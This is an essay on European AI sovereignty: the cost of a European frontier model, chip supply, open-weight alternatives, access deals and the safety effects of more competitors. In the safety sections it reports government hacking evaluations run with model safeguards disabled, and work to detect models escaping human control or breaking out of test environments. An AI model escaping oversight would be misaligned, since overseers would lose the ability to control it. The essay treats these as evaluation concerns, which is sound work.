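No government could pay for this alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts they would join reliably because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also offer any member a separate deal, such as guaranteed access to models and new data centres, in return for leaving. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in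 a form they couldn't take back.

A small group of leading researchers would run the project like a private company, because only that structure has produced frontier models so far. It would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and others, but not their management. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" with a technical staff to handle its relations with the project, so that the researchers wouldn't have to deal with governments.

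Europe could conceivably fund the project, which would cost $125 billion a year. If the EU paid for everything, that would be roughly 0.6% of its GDP and more than half of its annual budget. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the data-centre spending of America's largest technology companies at $670 billion for 2026 alone. Leicht compares the price to Germany's special debt packages. But most of this money would buy chips that last perhaps five years, whereas railways built with borrowed money would still be there in thirty.

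Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model within about two years. Data centres in most countries take at least that long to open, so the project would have to do most of the work for its first model on rented machines, which would probably belong to American companies.

Leicht expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to treat it as proof that the plan is absurd. He predicts, "In the real world, none of this will happen," and would rather manage Europe's dependence on American models for now. The budget is still useful, because anyone who proposes a frontier model for much less has to explain which of these items Europe can do without.

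### The cheaper route

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would share computing power, researchers and data, and would bet on new methods instead of trying to match American spending. They call this feasible, and the claim is easiest to test for computing power.

According to a count of known clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents between them in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. By the formula used earlier for JUPITER, all 79,000 would need six months for a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about the size of the largest in 2025. The partnership could therefore have trained one such model if everyone else had stopped using the machines. If experiments take up nine-tenths of research computing, as at OpenAI, the experiments and the final run would have taken about five years in total. The count misses many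 chips, but American cloud companies own a good part of those.

Abecassis and colleagues relied on new machines to close the gap, expecting five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU now plans seven smaller ones, which will have a combined 220,000 H100-equivalents when they open, probably from late 2028. Together they could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about 66 days. But Abecassis and colleagues also project that the cost of the leading run will rise almost fourteenfold between 2025 and 2028. If chip prices stay the same, a run of that size would occupy all seven sites for two and a half years, and if prices fall, the same money would buy an even larger run.

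Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. At the shares of research computing spending that Denain and Wu found for such runs, this also implies a total of $29–66 billion. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their projections may be too low. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. The proposal by Abecassis and colleagues is therefore cheaper than Leicht's, but it still requires tens of billions of dollars a year, far more than existing European programmes provide. They concede that keeping up would probably take "significantly more investments".

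Splitting the work between sites helps a little, because researchers can run experiments and adapt models in separate places without much loss, and some training methods work across several data centres. Training one very large model is harder to split, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want a few core facilities, which means most member countries would have to accept not hosting one.

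Most training text is already public, so sharing data would save less than it seems. The partners could split the cost of expert answers and offer companies preferential access in exchange for data. Under the GDPR, they couldn't simply take the medical or tax records that governments hold. The hope of recruiting researchers from abroad depends on the number 87, which is weak evidence of how many would come.

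The remaining option is to bet on new methods. Abecassis and colleagues argue that further progress may require better algorithms as well as more chips, and that a public project can pursue reliability or safety without short-term pressure for revenue. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that got close to the frontier with less money. But neither reached it, and DeepSeek relied partly on others' earlier discoveries.

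Leicht considers such bets long shots. If a better method exists, he expects a company with more chips and researchers to find it first. He is too pessimistic about discovery, because a company that earns billions from one method has less reason to look for a replacement. His stronger point is that good ideas spread quickly between laboratories. Google or OpenAI could apply a European discovery on a far larger scale within months, so Europe would need the chips to benefit from its own invention.

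The two proposals also disagree about the value of an attempt that falls short of the frontier. Leicht sees little, whereas Abecassis and colleagues call the investment "not all-or-nothing", though they admit that only a frontier-level model would solve the problem of dependence. A government that wants better research could reasonably fund a small version of the project, but should not expect it to protect against a repeat of June 2026.

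### The laboratory that Europe has founded

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment. It looks like the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name with more members. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027.

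The laboratory would be open and non-profit, and would get 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French report. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each does the work of an H100, a whole year's allowance comes to

$$10^8 \times 3{,}600 \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 1.4\times10^{26}$$

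operations. This is fourteen times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but less than a third of the largest run of 2025, with nothing left for experiments. OpenAI had about 150 times as much computing power in 2025.

EFAI is supposed to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it doesn't need to match OpenAI's computing power to be worthwhile. It resembles the exploratory part of what Abecassis and colleagues proposed, without the large training runs. If one of its ideas works, its members will have to decide quickly whether to pay for a model many times larger, and they have not yet announced how they would do that.

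### CERN or Airbus?

Supporters of a joint European project usually cite as a precedent either CERN, the physics laboratory founded in 1954, or Airbus, which began in 1970 as a Franco-German partnership to build an airliner that could compete with American ones.

| | CERN | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Member states, in proportion to national income | National aerospace companies, with government loans repaid from sales |
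| Who decided | A council with one vote per state | The partner companies, with governments closely involved |
| Who owned the result | Everyone, through open publication | The partners, who shared the profits |
| Pace | 14 years from approving the Large Hadron Collider to its first beam | Four years to the first airliner in service, about 33 to overtake Boeing in deliveries |

CERN's way of sharing costs would suit a laboratory like EFAI. Richer members pay more, and nobody loses when another country reads the results. But a frontier model's value depends partly on methods that developers keep secret. If the partnership published everything, rivals could copy the model. Otherwise, members would have to agree on who could use it and for what. Abecassis and colleagues suggest either equal licences for all members or rights proportional to each member's contribution.

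Leicht prefers a company modeled on Airbus. Governments would take the early risk and own the company, and could later sell part of it to private investors. A government that left early would forfeit its shares, which would discourage the defections he worries about. This structure suits a frontier developer better, since the developer eventually has to sell something. But Airbus could sell the same aircraft for decades, while a frontier model loses much of its value in a few months. Airbus also had time to catch up slowly, which a follower in AI may not have.

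Both organisations had to spread work among their members. For years each Airbus partner built its part of the aircraft in its own country, and the parts were then transported across Europe for assembly. Dividing AI computing power the same way would leave every member with a modest data centre instead of a frontier cluster. For this reason, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to leave daily decisions to the project's managers.

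Airbus also shows that a European project could face American pressure. Washington complained for decades about government loans to Airbus, and in 2019 it put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods after winning a case at the World Trade Organization. Airbus survived because it had its own sales and didn't depend on Boeing for parts, but a European frontier project would depend on American companies for its most important input.

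### Buying the chips from Nvidia

Both plans rely on American chips. Negele and colleagues give Nvidia 92% of the market, but that figure covers add-in graphics cards, including those for gaming PCs, so it isn't a good measure of Nvidia's share of AI chips. The alternatives, such as Google's or AMD's chips, also come from American companies. Buying from AMD instead of Nvidia might lower the price, but it wouldn't protect Europe from decisions by the US government.

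A European chip would not necessarily be free of US export controls. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims control over foreign-made goods that rely on certain American technology. This covers most advanced chips wherever they are made, including TSMC's, because its factories use American equipment. Airbus, ASML, Siemens and five other companies presented plans for a joint chip developer in Paris in December, according to *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt*. The venture appears to be aimed at AI for industry and would do little for a frontier project in the next few years. China can't supply the chips instead, since Huawei made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025 and Chinese companies want all of them.

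The US government has already tried to ration chips among its allies. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most EU member states and restricted access to closed models' weights, but the Trump administration revoked it. Leicht doubts that a government that blocked Fable 5 would let a foreign project buy millions of chips to build an equivalent.

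He also gives reasons why it might. Nvidia wants many customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. Chips are not dangerous in themselves the way hacking tools are, and American officials may not take a European project seriously enough to stop it. A project that bought its chips early could continue for some years after a ban, but it would fall behind as newer chips came out.

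Foreign shareholders, such as Samsung at Mistral, are a smaller worry than foreign suppliers. A minority shareholder can't switch off a model, though large investors may be able to block decisions or push for a sale to an American buyer. Foreign shareholders can also be useful, as Samsung makes the memory that AI chips need and has a reason to help Mistral get some. Leicht's publicly owned company would avoid the risk of a sale, but taxpayers would have to provide the money that investors like Samsung put into Mistral.

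### Is ASML a usable threat?

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against an American chip ban. If Washington stopped sales to the project, the coalition would stop supplying things that American chipmakers need, above all ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It could also withhold materials, and memory chips if South Korea or Japan joined. Nvidia would then lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf, because its chips couldn't be made without these supplies.

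Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build machines like ASML's and failed. The laser in each machine alone has 457,329 parts. Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could turn ASML's monopoly into much influence. ASML relies on American technology, including the lasers from its Cymer division, and many of its staff work in the United States, so Washington can put pressure on the company directly. Europe also depends on America for defence, cloud services and energy, and could lose far more in those areas than it would gain in chips.

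The logic of the threat is simple enough to write down. Suppose that Washington sees a benefit $B$ in blocking the project, expects damage $D$ if Europe retaliates, and puts the probability of retaliation at $q$. It will hold back if

$$qD > B$$

ASML makes $D$ large. Leicht is counting on $B$ being small because Americans will expect the project to fail. But $B$ grows as the project gets closer to the frontier, so the protection would be weakest when the project was succeeding.

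The probability $q$ is also doubtful, because carrying out the threat would hurt Europe. ASML sells its machines to the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make chips for everyone, including the project. The machines already there would keep running, so refusing to sell new ones would slow the expansion of chip production without stopping it. Refusing to maintain the existing machines would disrupt production sooner, but could violate the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Either step would punish TSMC for a decision the US government made.

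Negele and colleagues add that the EU doesn't control exports of the machines. National governments are mainly responsible for export licences, so the decision would rest with the Netherlands. American pressure has already led the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced machines to China and later to restrict some older types. So far, the United States has used ASML's monopoly more effectively than the EU has. The coalition would need the Dutch to commit in advance to a step that could badly damage their most valuable company, and it would have to offer them something in return.

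## Could Europe do without a frontier model of its own?

On 16 September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could get the greatest value from frontier AI without developing it itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. A year earlier, in *State of the Union 2025*, she had called a European AI "essential for our future independence" (von der Leyen, 2025).

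The shift is smaller than the two speeches suggest. In 2025 she promised gigafactories where start-ups could train their next models, but didn't say that any of them would lead the world. Less than three months after the 2026 speech, the Commission also helped to launch EFAI, the joint research laboratory. Even so, the emphasis has moved towards applications. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives by November for health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, where the Commission thinks Europe has the data. Mistral's Arthur Mensch says that leaving the frontier to others is surrender.

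A Europe without its own frontier model would still need models from somewhere, and every possible source has a weakness.

### Use foreign models well

The best academic support for von der Leyen's position comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy than from inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemistry around 1900, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it had more mechanical engineers who could put new machines into ordinary factories. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms of all kinds made wider use of computers. In Ding's account, the scarce resource is a large number of people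 with ordinary engineering skills.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The rate ranged from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. The US Census Bureau put the American rate at roughly 18% at the end of 2025, but its survey includes the smallest firms and covers only AI use in the previous two weeks. American firms would probably be ahead in a like-for-like comparison. Negele and colleagues judged in late 2025 that European adoption was mixed and probably somewhat behind the American level.

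Some arithmetic shows why adoption matters so much. If a share $a$ of firms uses AI and each gains $g$ on average, the economy's gain is roughly

$$G = a \times g$$

Bringing the whole EU up to Denmark's rate would multiply $a$ by 2.1. A better model would have to be worth 2.1 times as much to each user to have the same effect. A few months of progress might do that for a company that writes software, but hardly for one that uses AI to answer emails. (Counting firms ignores how much each one uses AI, and Romanian firms may have less to gain than Danish ones.)

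OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) calls the gap between what frontier AI can do and what people do with it the "capability overhang". OpenAI sells products meant to close this gap, but an example from Brussels supports its claim that the gap exists. Grimm writes in *Getting frontier access* that Commission staff may not put private material into closed models, so they have to use outdated Llama models on the Commission's own servers, although much better open-weight models exist. Grimm adds that officials who see only these models find it hard to take AI-driven hacking seriously.

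Ding's argument is weaker when applied to AI because his historical winners owned what they adopted. An American factory that bought a machine tool in 1900 kept it whatever the maker's government did next, but a company that subscribes to a model can lose access overnight, and the more thoroughly it has adopted AI, the more it loses. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some businesses stopped mid-task when Fable 5 went offline, although few had come to rely on it. They add that access could also change without a government order, because the leading developers depend on investors' confidence, and if that collapsed, a new owner might run the service on different terms.

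Ward-Jackson and McBride call an adoption-first strategy economically rational, but object that it leaves Europe with no fallback in a crisis. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface, quoted by Soares and Jahangir, worries about a more gradual risk. She says Europe does not need to win the race for scale, but does need enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage it gains in applications.

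### Run open-weight models on European machines

Nobody can switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded. But such a model is weaker than those at the frontier, and people disagree about how much this matters.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at about the time Washington shut down Fable 5. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz describes trying GLM-5.2 for programming. He thought it could do most of what he used American models for, with more guidance and checking, and estimated that it was five to six months behind Mythos and Fable. For legal research he uses much smaller Qwen models and tests them with a frontier model. He warns that getting good work out of a weaker model takes time and expensive expertise, which can cancel out the lower price.

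He thinks it would be a dangerous mistake to conclude that a gap of a few months doesn't matter. A defender has to secure a whole network, while an attacker needs one hole in it, so the side with the better model may have a decisive advantage while the gap lasts. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested this kind of gap in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results for Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking:

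| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent flaws in the V8 browser engine that the model turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The samples are small, and Moonshot has since released a better model. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards. That makes the comparison fair for a defence ministry worried about what a foreign intelligence service could do, but the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary European customer loses by running Kimi, because the public version of Fable refuses much of this work.

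A defender with only a weak model can still do a lot. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-driven attacks so far have mostly used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A town hall can fix those without any frontier model.

Abecassis and colleagues made three objections to relying on open weights in November 2025. Their objection about licences applies more to some publishers than others, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 is far more permissive than Meta's for Llama. They also expected the gap with closed models to widen. A year later, the best open model is still only about three months behind, although models now improve more in a month than they did then.

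Their remaining objection, that security agencies will press developers not to publish dangerous models, is the serious one. Abecassis and colleagues note that governments justified strict controls on cryptography on national security grounds. Woodward and Rogoyski use the same history to make nearly the opposite point. They argue that the American controls on encryption failed because academics and programmers kept publishing it, and that Washington had largely dropped them by 2000. That failure is less reassuring for AI, because a few mathematicians could reinvent an encryption method, but nobody can reinvent a frontier model without a very large data centre. Governments can still stop the next release, even though they can't recall weights that are already public.

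Most of those releases now come from China. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Reuters report from the summer that Beijing might consider limits of its own. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Chinese open models would therefore probably keep coming, but a licensing office could refuse to approve them.

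Europeans can also keep training an open model after they download it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on this method, argues that sovereignty is a spectrum and that extra training could close the remaining gap with closed models, or even make an adapted model better than some of the world's best. The evidence that extra training can do this is thin, and Cyron and Jitsev have seen no sign that anyone can bring an older free model up to the standard of the next generation. Adapting a model to a language or a profession is much more realistic. According to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report on open source, Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis of its national model on the grounds that sovereignty means owning the adaptation.

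### Stay a few months behind

Leicht thinks a European fast-follower would solve the wrong problem. Europe would need its own model only if Washington cut off access to the best ones, and in that case a second-rate model would not protect Europe.

Abecassis and colleagues reject fast-following too, because they expect its disadvantages to grow. The leaders would earn the revenue that pays for the next model, the follower would need subsidies indefinitely, and an economy that ran on older models would be less efficient. But the economy would lose efficiency only if governments made companies use the follower's model, which governments don't have to do.

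Leicht's argument is neat, but it covers only the two ends of a range, and what happened in 2026 fell in between. Suppose that Americans get a new model today and Europeans get it after $d$ months. If a European follower reaches the same level after $L$ months, it gives Europe

$$\max(0,\ d - L)$$

months of better AI than importing would. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 about three months after its release. The best Chinese developer is about three months behind on general tests, so a European follower of that quality would roughly have broken even. Mistral, at eight months or more, would not have helped. A follower that relies on distilling released models is in a worse position still, because it has to wait for the release before it can start, so $L$ is always greater than $d$. To be useful during a delay, a follower has to do its own research, and this costs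 much more.

CEPS (2026) sees a possible benefit in the delay before open models catch up with a dangerous capability. If developers give defenders access first, defenders can use those months to make repairs. But Anthropic's early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and a European bank outside that group would have to wait as long as a criminal.

Access can also be partial. Fable 5 came back in July with tighter safeguards, so most Europeans have a very good model that refuses some kinds of security work. A follower's weaker model can be more useful if it does the work, as Hugging Face's security team found when it turned to a Chinese model in July. The Commission's staff have a similar problem with private documents, which they can't put into American models however open access is. They would gain from a good European model on their own servers.

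Leicht concedes some of this. A follower slightly weakens the American developers' bargaining position, he writes, and it gives secure access where the frontier doesn't matter. It also lets companies train a model on data they don't want to share. The effect on bargaining is easy to state. If a follower's model costs $c$ and the best model's extra quality is worth $q$ to a customer, the seller of the best model can't charge that customer more than

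$$p_{\max} = c + q$$

The follower's existence greatly benefits a firm that translates manuals, which has a small $q$, but hardly benefits a team defending a power grid, which has a very large $q$.

Chinese open models already provide most of these advantages, and Europeans didn't pay to develop them. A European follower would help mainly where Europeans can't accept a Chinese model, as in defence, or if Beijing stops the releases. That is worth paying for if the price is right. South Korea plans to spend $3.5 billion of public money on matching the leading Chinese open models, less than 1% of Leicht's budget for a frontier project. Leicht would encourage followers if ordinary economic policy could produce them.

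Public purchasing is one such policy. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to direct some of its public procurement spending, roughly €2 trillion a year, to European open-weight developers, especially in areas where sovereignty matters, such as cybersecurity. Most of that money goes on things like roads and medicines, but a thousandth of it would be €2 billion a year, about twice the revenue Mistral expects in 2026.

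### Sign an access deal

Any access deal has to include Washington, which can overrule the developers. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June could admit selected companies as well as countries, according to GenAI Community's *The G7 AI Debate Is a Strategic Warning for Europe* (2026), a newsletter that cites Reuters. A list of companies would suit large firms such as Airbus better than small hospitals, and it would let Washington decide which Europeans get access.

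The Record reports that the EU is planning a blueprint with its own criteria for giving EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers access to frontier models. The blueprint will also include contingency measures for times when access is restricted. The criteria would not bind American companies or the White House, but European negotiators could use them to decide whose access to request first.

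Assurances between allies have a mixed history. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski think that assurances about AI are even less credible, since the models belong to private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. Europe might still settle for assurances this time, because a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for its independence.

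Barczentewicz wants to make cutting off Europe too damaging to the US for Washington to consider. Europe would speed up permits and grid connections, build a lot of computing capacity and host American companies' work on it, so a cut-off would hurt American customers as well.

Under this plan, Washington could still bar Europeans from a model while the machines in Europe kept serving Americans, unless a European government was prepared to turn them off in response. The June order went ahead even though it harmed American customers. Europe also hosts only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Leicht admits that rational economic incentives don't truly bind the present administration, but he still considers access deals and mutual dependence Europe's best option.

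The EU's own rules may hinder a deal. In the week the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, member states agreed to join Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, and to buy American AI chips. But the exception for approved countries at the Act's third level would not cover those whose rules "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". Barczentewicz argues that, read literally, this rules out any country with export controls. He objects that Europe would give up the best AI in defence and intelligence, where it needs it most. A cut-off would also damage those services most, so they need a good American model for daily use and another model to fall back on.

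### Keep the skill in reserve

Ward-Jackson and McBride published their proposal for "AI latency" a month before the June cut-off. They want every coalition member to bring a national base of people who can build and adapt open models. France could use Mistral, Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, and Britain an enlarged AI Security Institute or Incubator for AI. They say members would also need an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's promise of mutual defence, and that sudden export restrictions or the loss of access in critical sectors could count as a crisis.

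June 2026 would have been a difficult first test for a coalition because it wasn't clear how long the closure would last. Starting an expensive training run on the first day would have wasted money, but waiting a month would have delayed the model by a month if the closure had lasted. To avoid some of this, ministries could switch to an open-weight model within days, and the coalition could start training only if the closure lasted.

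The comparison with Japan's nuclear industry also has limits. Plutonium keeps for a very long time and the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but model-building methods go out of date within a year or two, so the engineers would have to practise on each new generation. Latent nuclear capability can also deter a potential attacker. A European AI reserve would not have deterred Washington in June, because Washington was not trying to coerce Europe. Latent AI capability is a fallback, and its value depends on how quickly Europe could turn it into a working model.

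A government could store all the leading open-weight models at almost no cost and would still have them if the releases stopped. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The chips to run a stored model for millions of people are expensive, and Europe is short of them.

### Access open, delayed or closed

Building a frontier model is the most expensive form of insurance. Suppose that the chance of a long closure in any year is $p$ and the chance that the project succeeds is $s$. Let $D$ be the yearly damage that a European frontier model would prevent beyond what the cheaper fallbacks prevent, and $C$ the yearly cost. Building pays if

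$$p \times s \times D > C$$

Leicht's budget is roughly 0.6% of the EU's GDP a year. If the project has a 50% chance of success and the chance of a closure is 10%, $D$ would have to exceed 12% of GDP, about twice the fall in the EU's output in the pandemic year of 2020. If the chance of a closure is 50%, the threshold falls to 2.4%. The calculation leaves out anything the model earns and any military losses, which GDP doesn't measure. The answer depends heavily on the chance of a long closure, and a cut-off of less than three weeks is poor evidence of that chance.

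In the table, "delayed" means that Europeans get the best American models months late or in a restricted version, and "closed" means that they get none of them for a year or more. Chinese developers keep publishing weights in all three futures.

| Strategy | Access open | Access delayed | Access closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use foreign models | Best choice: newest models, lowest cost | Good enough for most firms, weak for cyber defence | Fails, and the heaviest users lose most |
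| Run open-weight models | Useful for private data and cheap routine work | About as good as the delayed American models if the delay is three months | Keeps hospitals and offices running, some months behind |
| Fund a fast-follower | Small gain in bargaining power and privacy | Helps if its lag is shorter than the delay, or if the American version refuses the task | Adds most in defence, where Chinese models are unacceptable |
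| Sign an access deal | Adds little | Most useful here: can shorten the wait for those on the list | Has already failed |
| Keep the skill in reserve | Costs little, and the engineers do useful work | Too slow for a short delay | Restores a basic service, but not the frontier |
| Build a frontier model | Costs about $125 billion a year for something Europe could buy | Valuable mainly to armies and security agencies | The only full replacement, if it succeeds and the chips keep coming |

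## Would a European frontier developer make AI safer?

A European frontier developer would probably make little difference to AI safety while it trailed the leaders by many months. If it caught up, it could help or harm safety. Supporters say it would teach European regulators how frontier models work and give Europe more say in international agreements. Critics say it would be one more competitor with a reason to release models early.

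### Do regulators need people who have built models?

A model may refuse a dangerous task it could do, or fail because the testers gave it poor tools. To find out what it can do, testers switch off its safeguards, connect it to other software and sometimes train it further on the task. People who have built such models know how to do this, and they can guess where a developer took shortcuts.

For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* argues that Europe must be able to develop frontier systems, as well as evaluate them, if it wants to shape global rules. Nicole Lemke of interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. Cyron and Jitsev go further and say evaluators need experience building models.

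Britain is the best example of a country that contributes to AI safety without a national frontier model. Its AI Security Institute published tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within six days, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill.

The EU has legal powers but a small testing staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. Another count, from August, put the safety unit at 36.

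| | EU AI Office | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Can demand it since August 2026 | Needs the developer's consent |
| Power over developers | Can order changes, restrict a model and impose fines | None of its own |
| Experience with Mythos | ENISA, another EU body, began testing Mythos 5 about three months after release | Published tests of an earlier version within six days, but missed 5.1 before launch |
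| Outside help | 60 advisers and hired specialists | Joint tests with its American counterpart |

The Commission relies on outsiders for much of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, most of them at universities, who advise the AI Office for two years at a time. One of them, Jacob Hilton, is a former OpenAI researcher. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has also hired METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, to help spot signs of models escaping human control. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, now advises the AI Office on testing.

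Regulators therefore need some people with experience of building models, but that experience can come from a foreign company. Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain does have an advantage in recruiting such people, because DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the EU has few comparable employers.

The Centre for Future Generations also wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay. Hiring a hundred at €500,000 each would cost €50 million a year, about a twentieth of the initial funding for EFAI, the new European research laboratory. EFAI could train more experts by building medium-sized models. Their experience would be limited, because some dangerous behaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment, may appear only in the most capable models.

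### Would a public developer take more care?

Abecassis and colleagues expect a public project to be free of short-term pressure for revenue, so it could delay a release or publish its test results. EFAI, as an open non-profit, could do the same.

But politicians also set deadlines. Governments would be paying for a frontier model to reduce their dependence on American ones, so each month of delay would weaken the case for the project. A late project can't easily buy more chips or find more researchers, but it can shorten testing, which comes near the end of the schedule and whose absence may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. In January 1986 NASA, a public agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger against the advice of engineers at the company that made its booster rockets. Seven astronauts died, and the official inquiry listed schedule pressure among the contributing causes.

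The AI Act's safety duties would also apply to a European developer, and the AI Office could inspect it more easily than a company in San Francisco. However, the Commission helped to found EFAI, and the AI Office runs the expert forum on building European frontier models, so the office would be judging a project that its own colleagues had promoted. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split up the agency in 1974. A separate evaluator for publicly funded European models would reduce the conflict of interest.

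### Two developers, then three

The worry about competition is easier to assess with a simple example, using invented figures. Two developers have each finished a model, and each can release it now or spend three months testing it. The customers are worth €12 billion. Developers that release at the same time share the customers equally, but if one releases early, it takes them all. Releasing without testing costs a developer €7 billion on average in lawsuits, accidents and lost reputation. (Harm to everyone else comes on top, but the developer doesn't pay for it.)

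| What the others do | Profit from testing | Profit from releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers: the other tests | €6bn | €5bn |
| Two developers: the other releases now | 0 | –€1bn |
| Three developers: both others test | €4bn | €5bn |
| Three developers: one other releases now | 0 | –€1bn |

With two developers, both test their models, because testing earns each of them more whatever the other does. A third developer cuts each share from €6 billion to €4 billion, which makes it more profitable to release early when the others are testing. Once one does, the other two still prefer to test, because half of the early market would not cover the risk. The third developer therefore causes one untested release where there would have been none.

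More generally, let $M$ be the value of the market, $n$ the number of equal developers and $L$ the expected loss from skipping tests. Let $c$ be the share of its rivals' customers that an early release wins, which is 1 in the example. Rushing pays if the others are testing and

$$c\,M\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) > L$$

The left side is €6 billion with two developers and €8 billion with three, and $L$ is €7 billion. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm, which is in effect a claim that $L$ is large (quoted in The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

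The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for a European developer:

- The newcomer is as strong as the others. If it had only €1 billion of the market, the two leaders would keep €5.5 billion each by testing and would still not rush. Their choice changes only when the newcomer takes more than €2 billion, a sixth of the market. Mistral is far below that.
- There were only two developers before. Going from two to three raises the left side by a third, but going from six to seven raises it by only 3%. The real race already includes several American and Chinese companies.
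- Being first wins everything. If an early release attracted only half of the rivals' customers, rushing would not pay even with three developers.
- Each developer can pay for its mistakes. A start-up worth €1 billion can't lose €7 billion, because it goes bankrupt first. A small private developer may therefore be more reckless than a large one. A state-owned developer would have taxpayers behind it, so the full loss would count, provided that its managers cared about it.

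A third developer could also ease the pressure to rush if it changed what customers expect. Promising to test its own model would not be enough, because the other two would still have smaller shares and the same temptation to rush. If a tenth of customers refused to buy untested models, rushing with three developers would earn €3.8 billion, less than the €4 billion from testing. A careful European developer might set this standard by showing that a well-tested model can be good enough to buy. Even without such a developer, public buyers could insist on tested models, and a regulator could have the same effect with fines that raised the expected loss above €8 billion.

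On these assumptions, a European developer well behind the leaders would add little pressure. One that caught up with them would add some, though probably not much, because the race is already crowded.

### A say in agreements, and one more signatory

Owning a frontier model might give Europe more influence over international rules, because a government can offer to slow down its own developer if other governments slow theirs. There is little evidence of this effect so far. Mistral and Canada's Cohere were among the smaller developers due at the G7 lunch in June 2026, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). France was hosting, so Mistral's invitation is weak evidence of its importance. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the summit to call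 for a coalition led by the United States, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Von der Leyen asked the G7 countries to work together through independent bodies that would evaluate models before release, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

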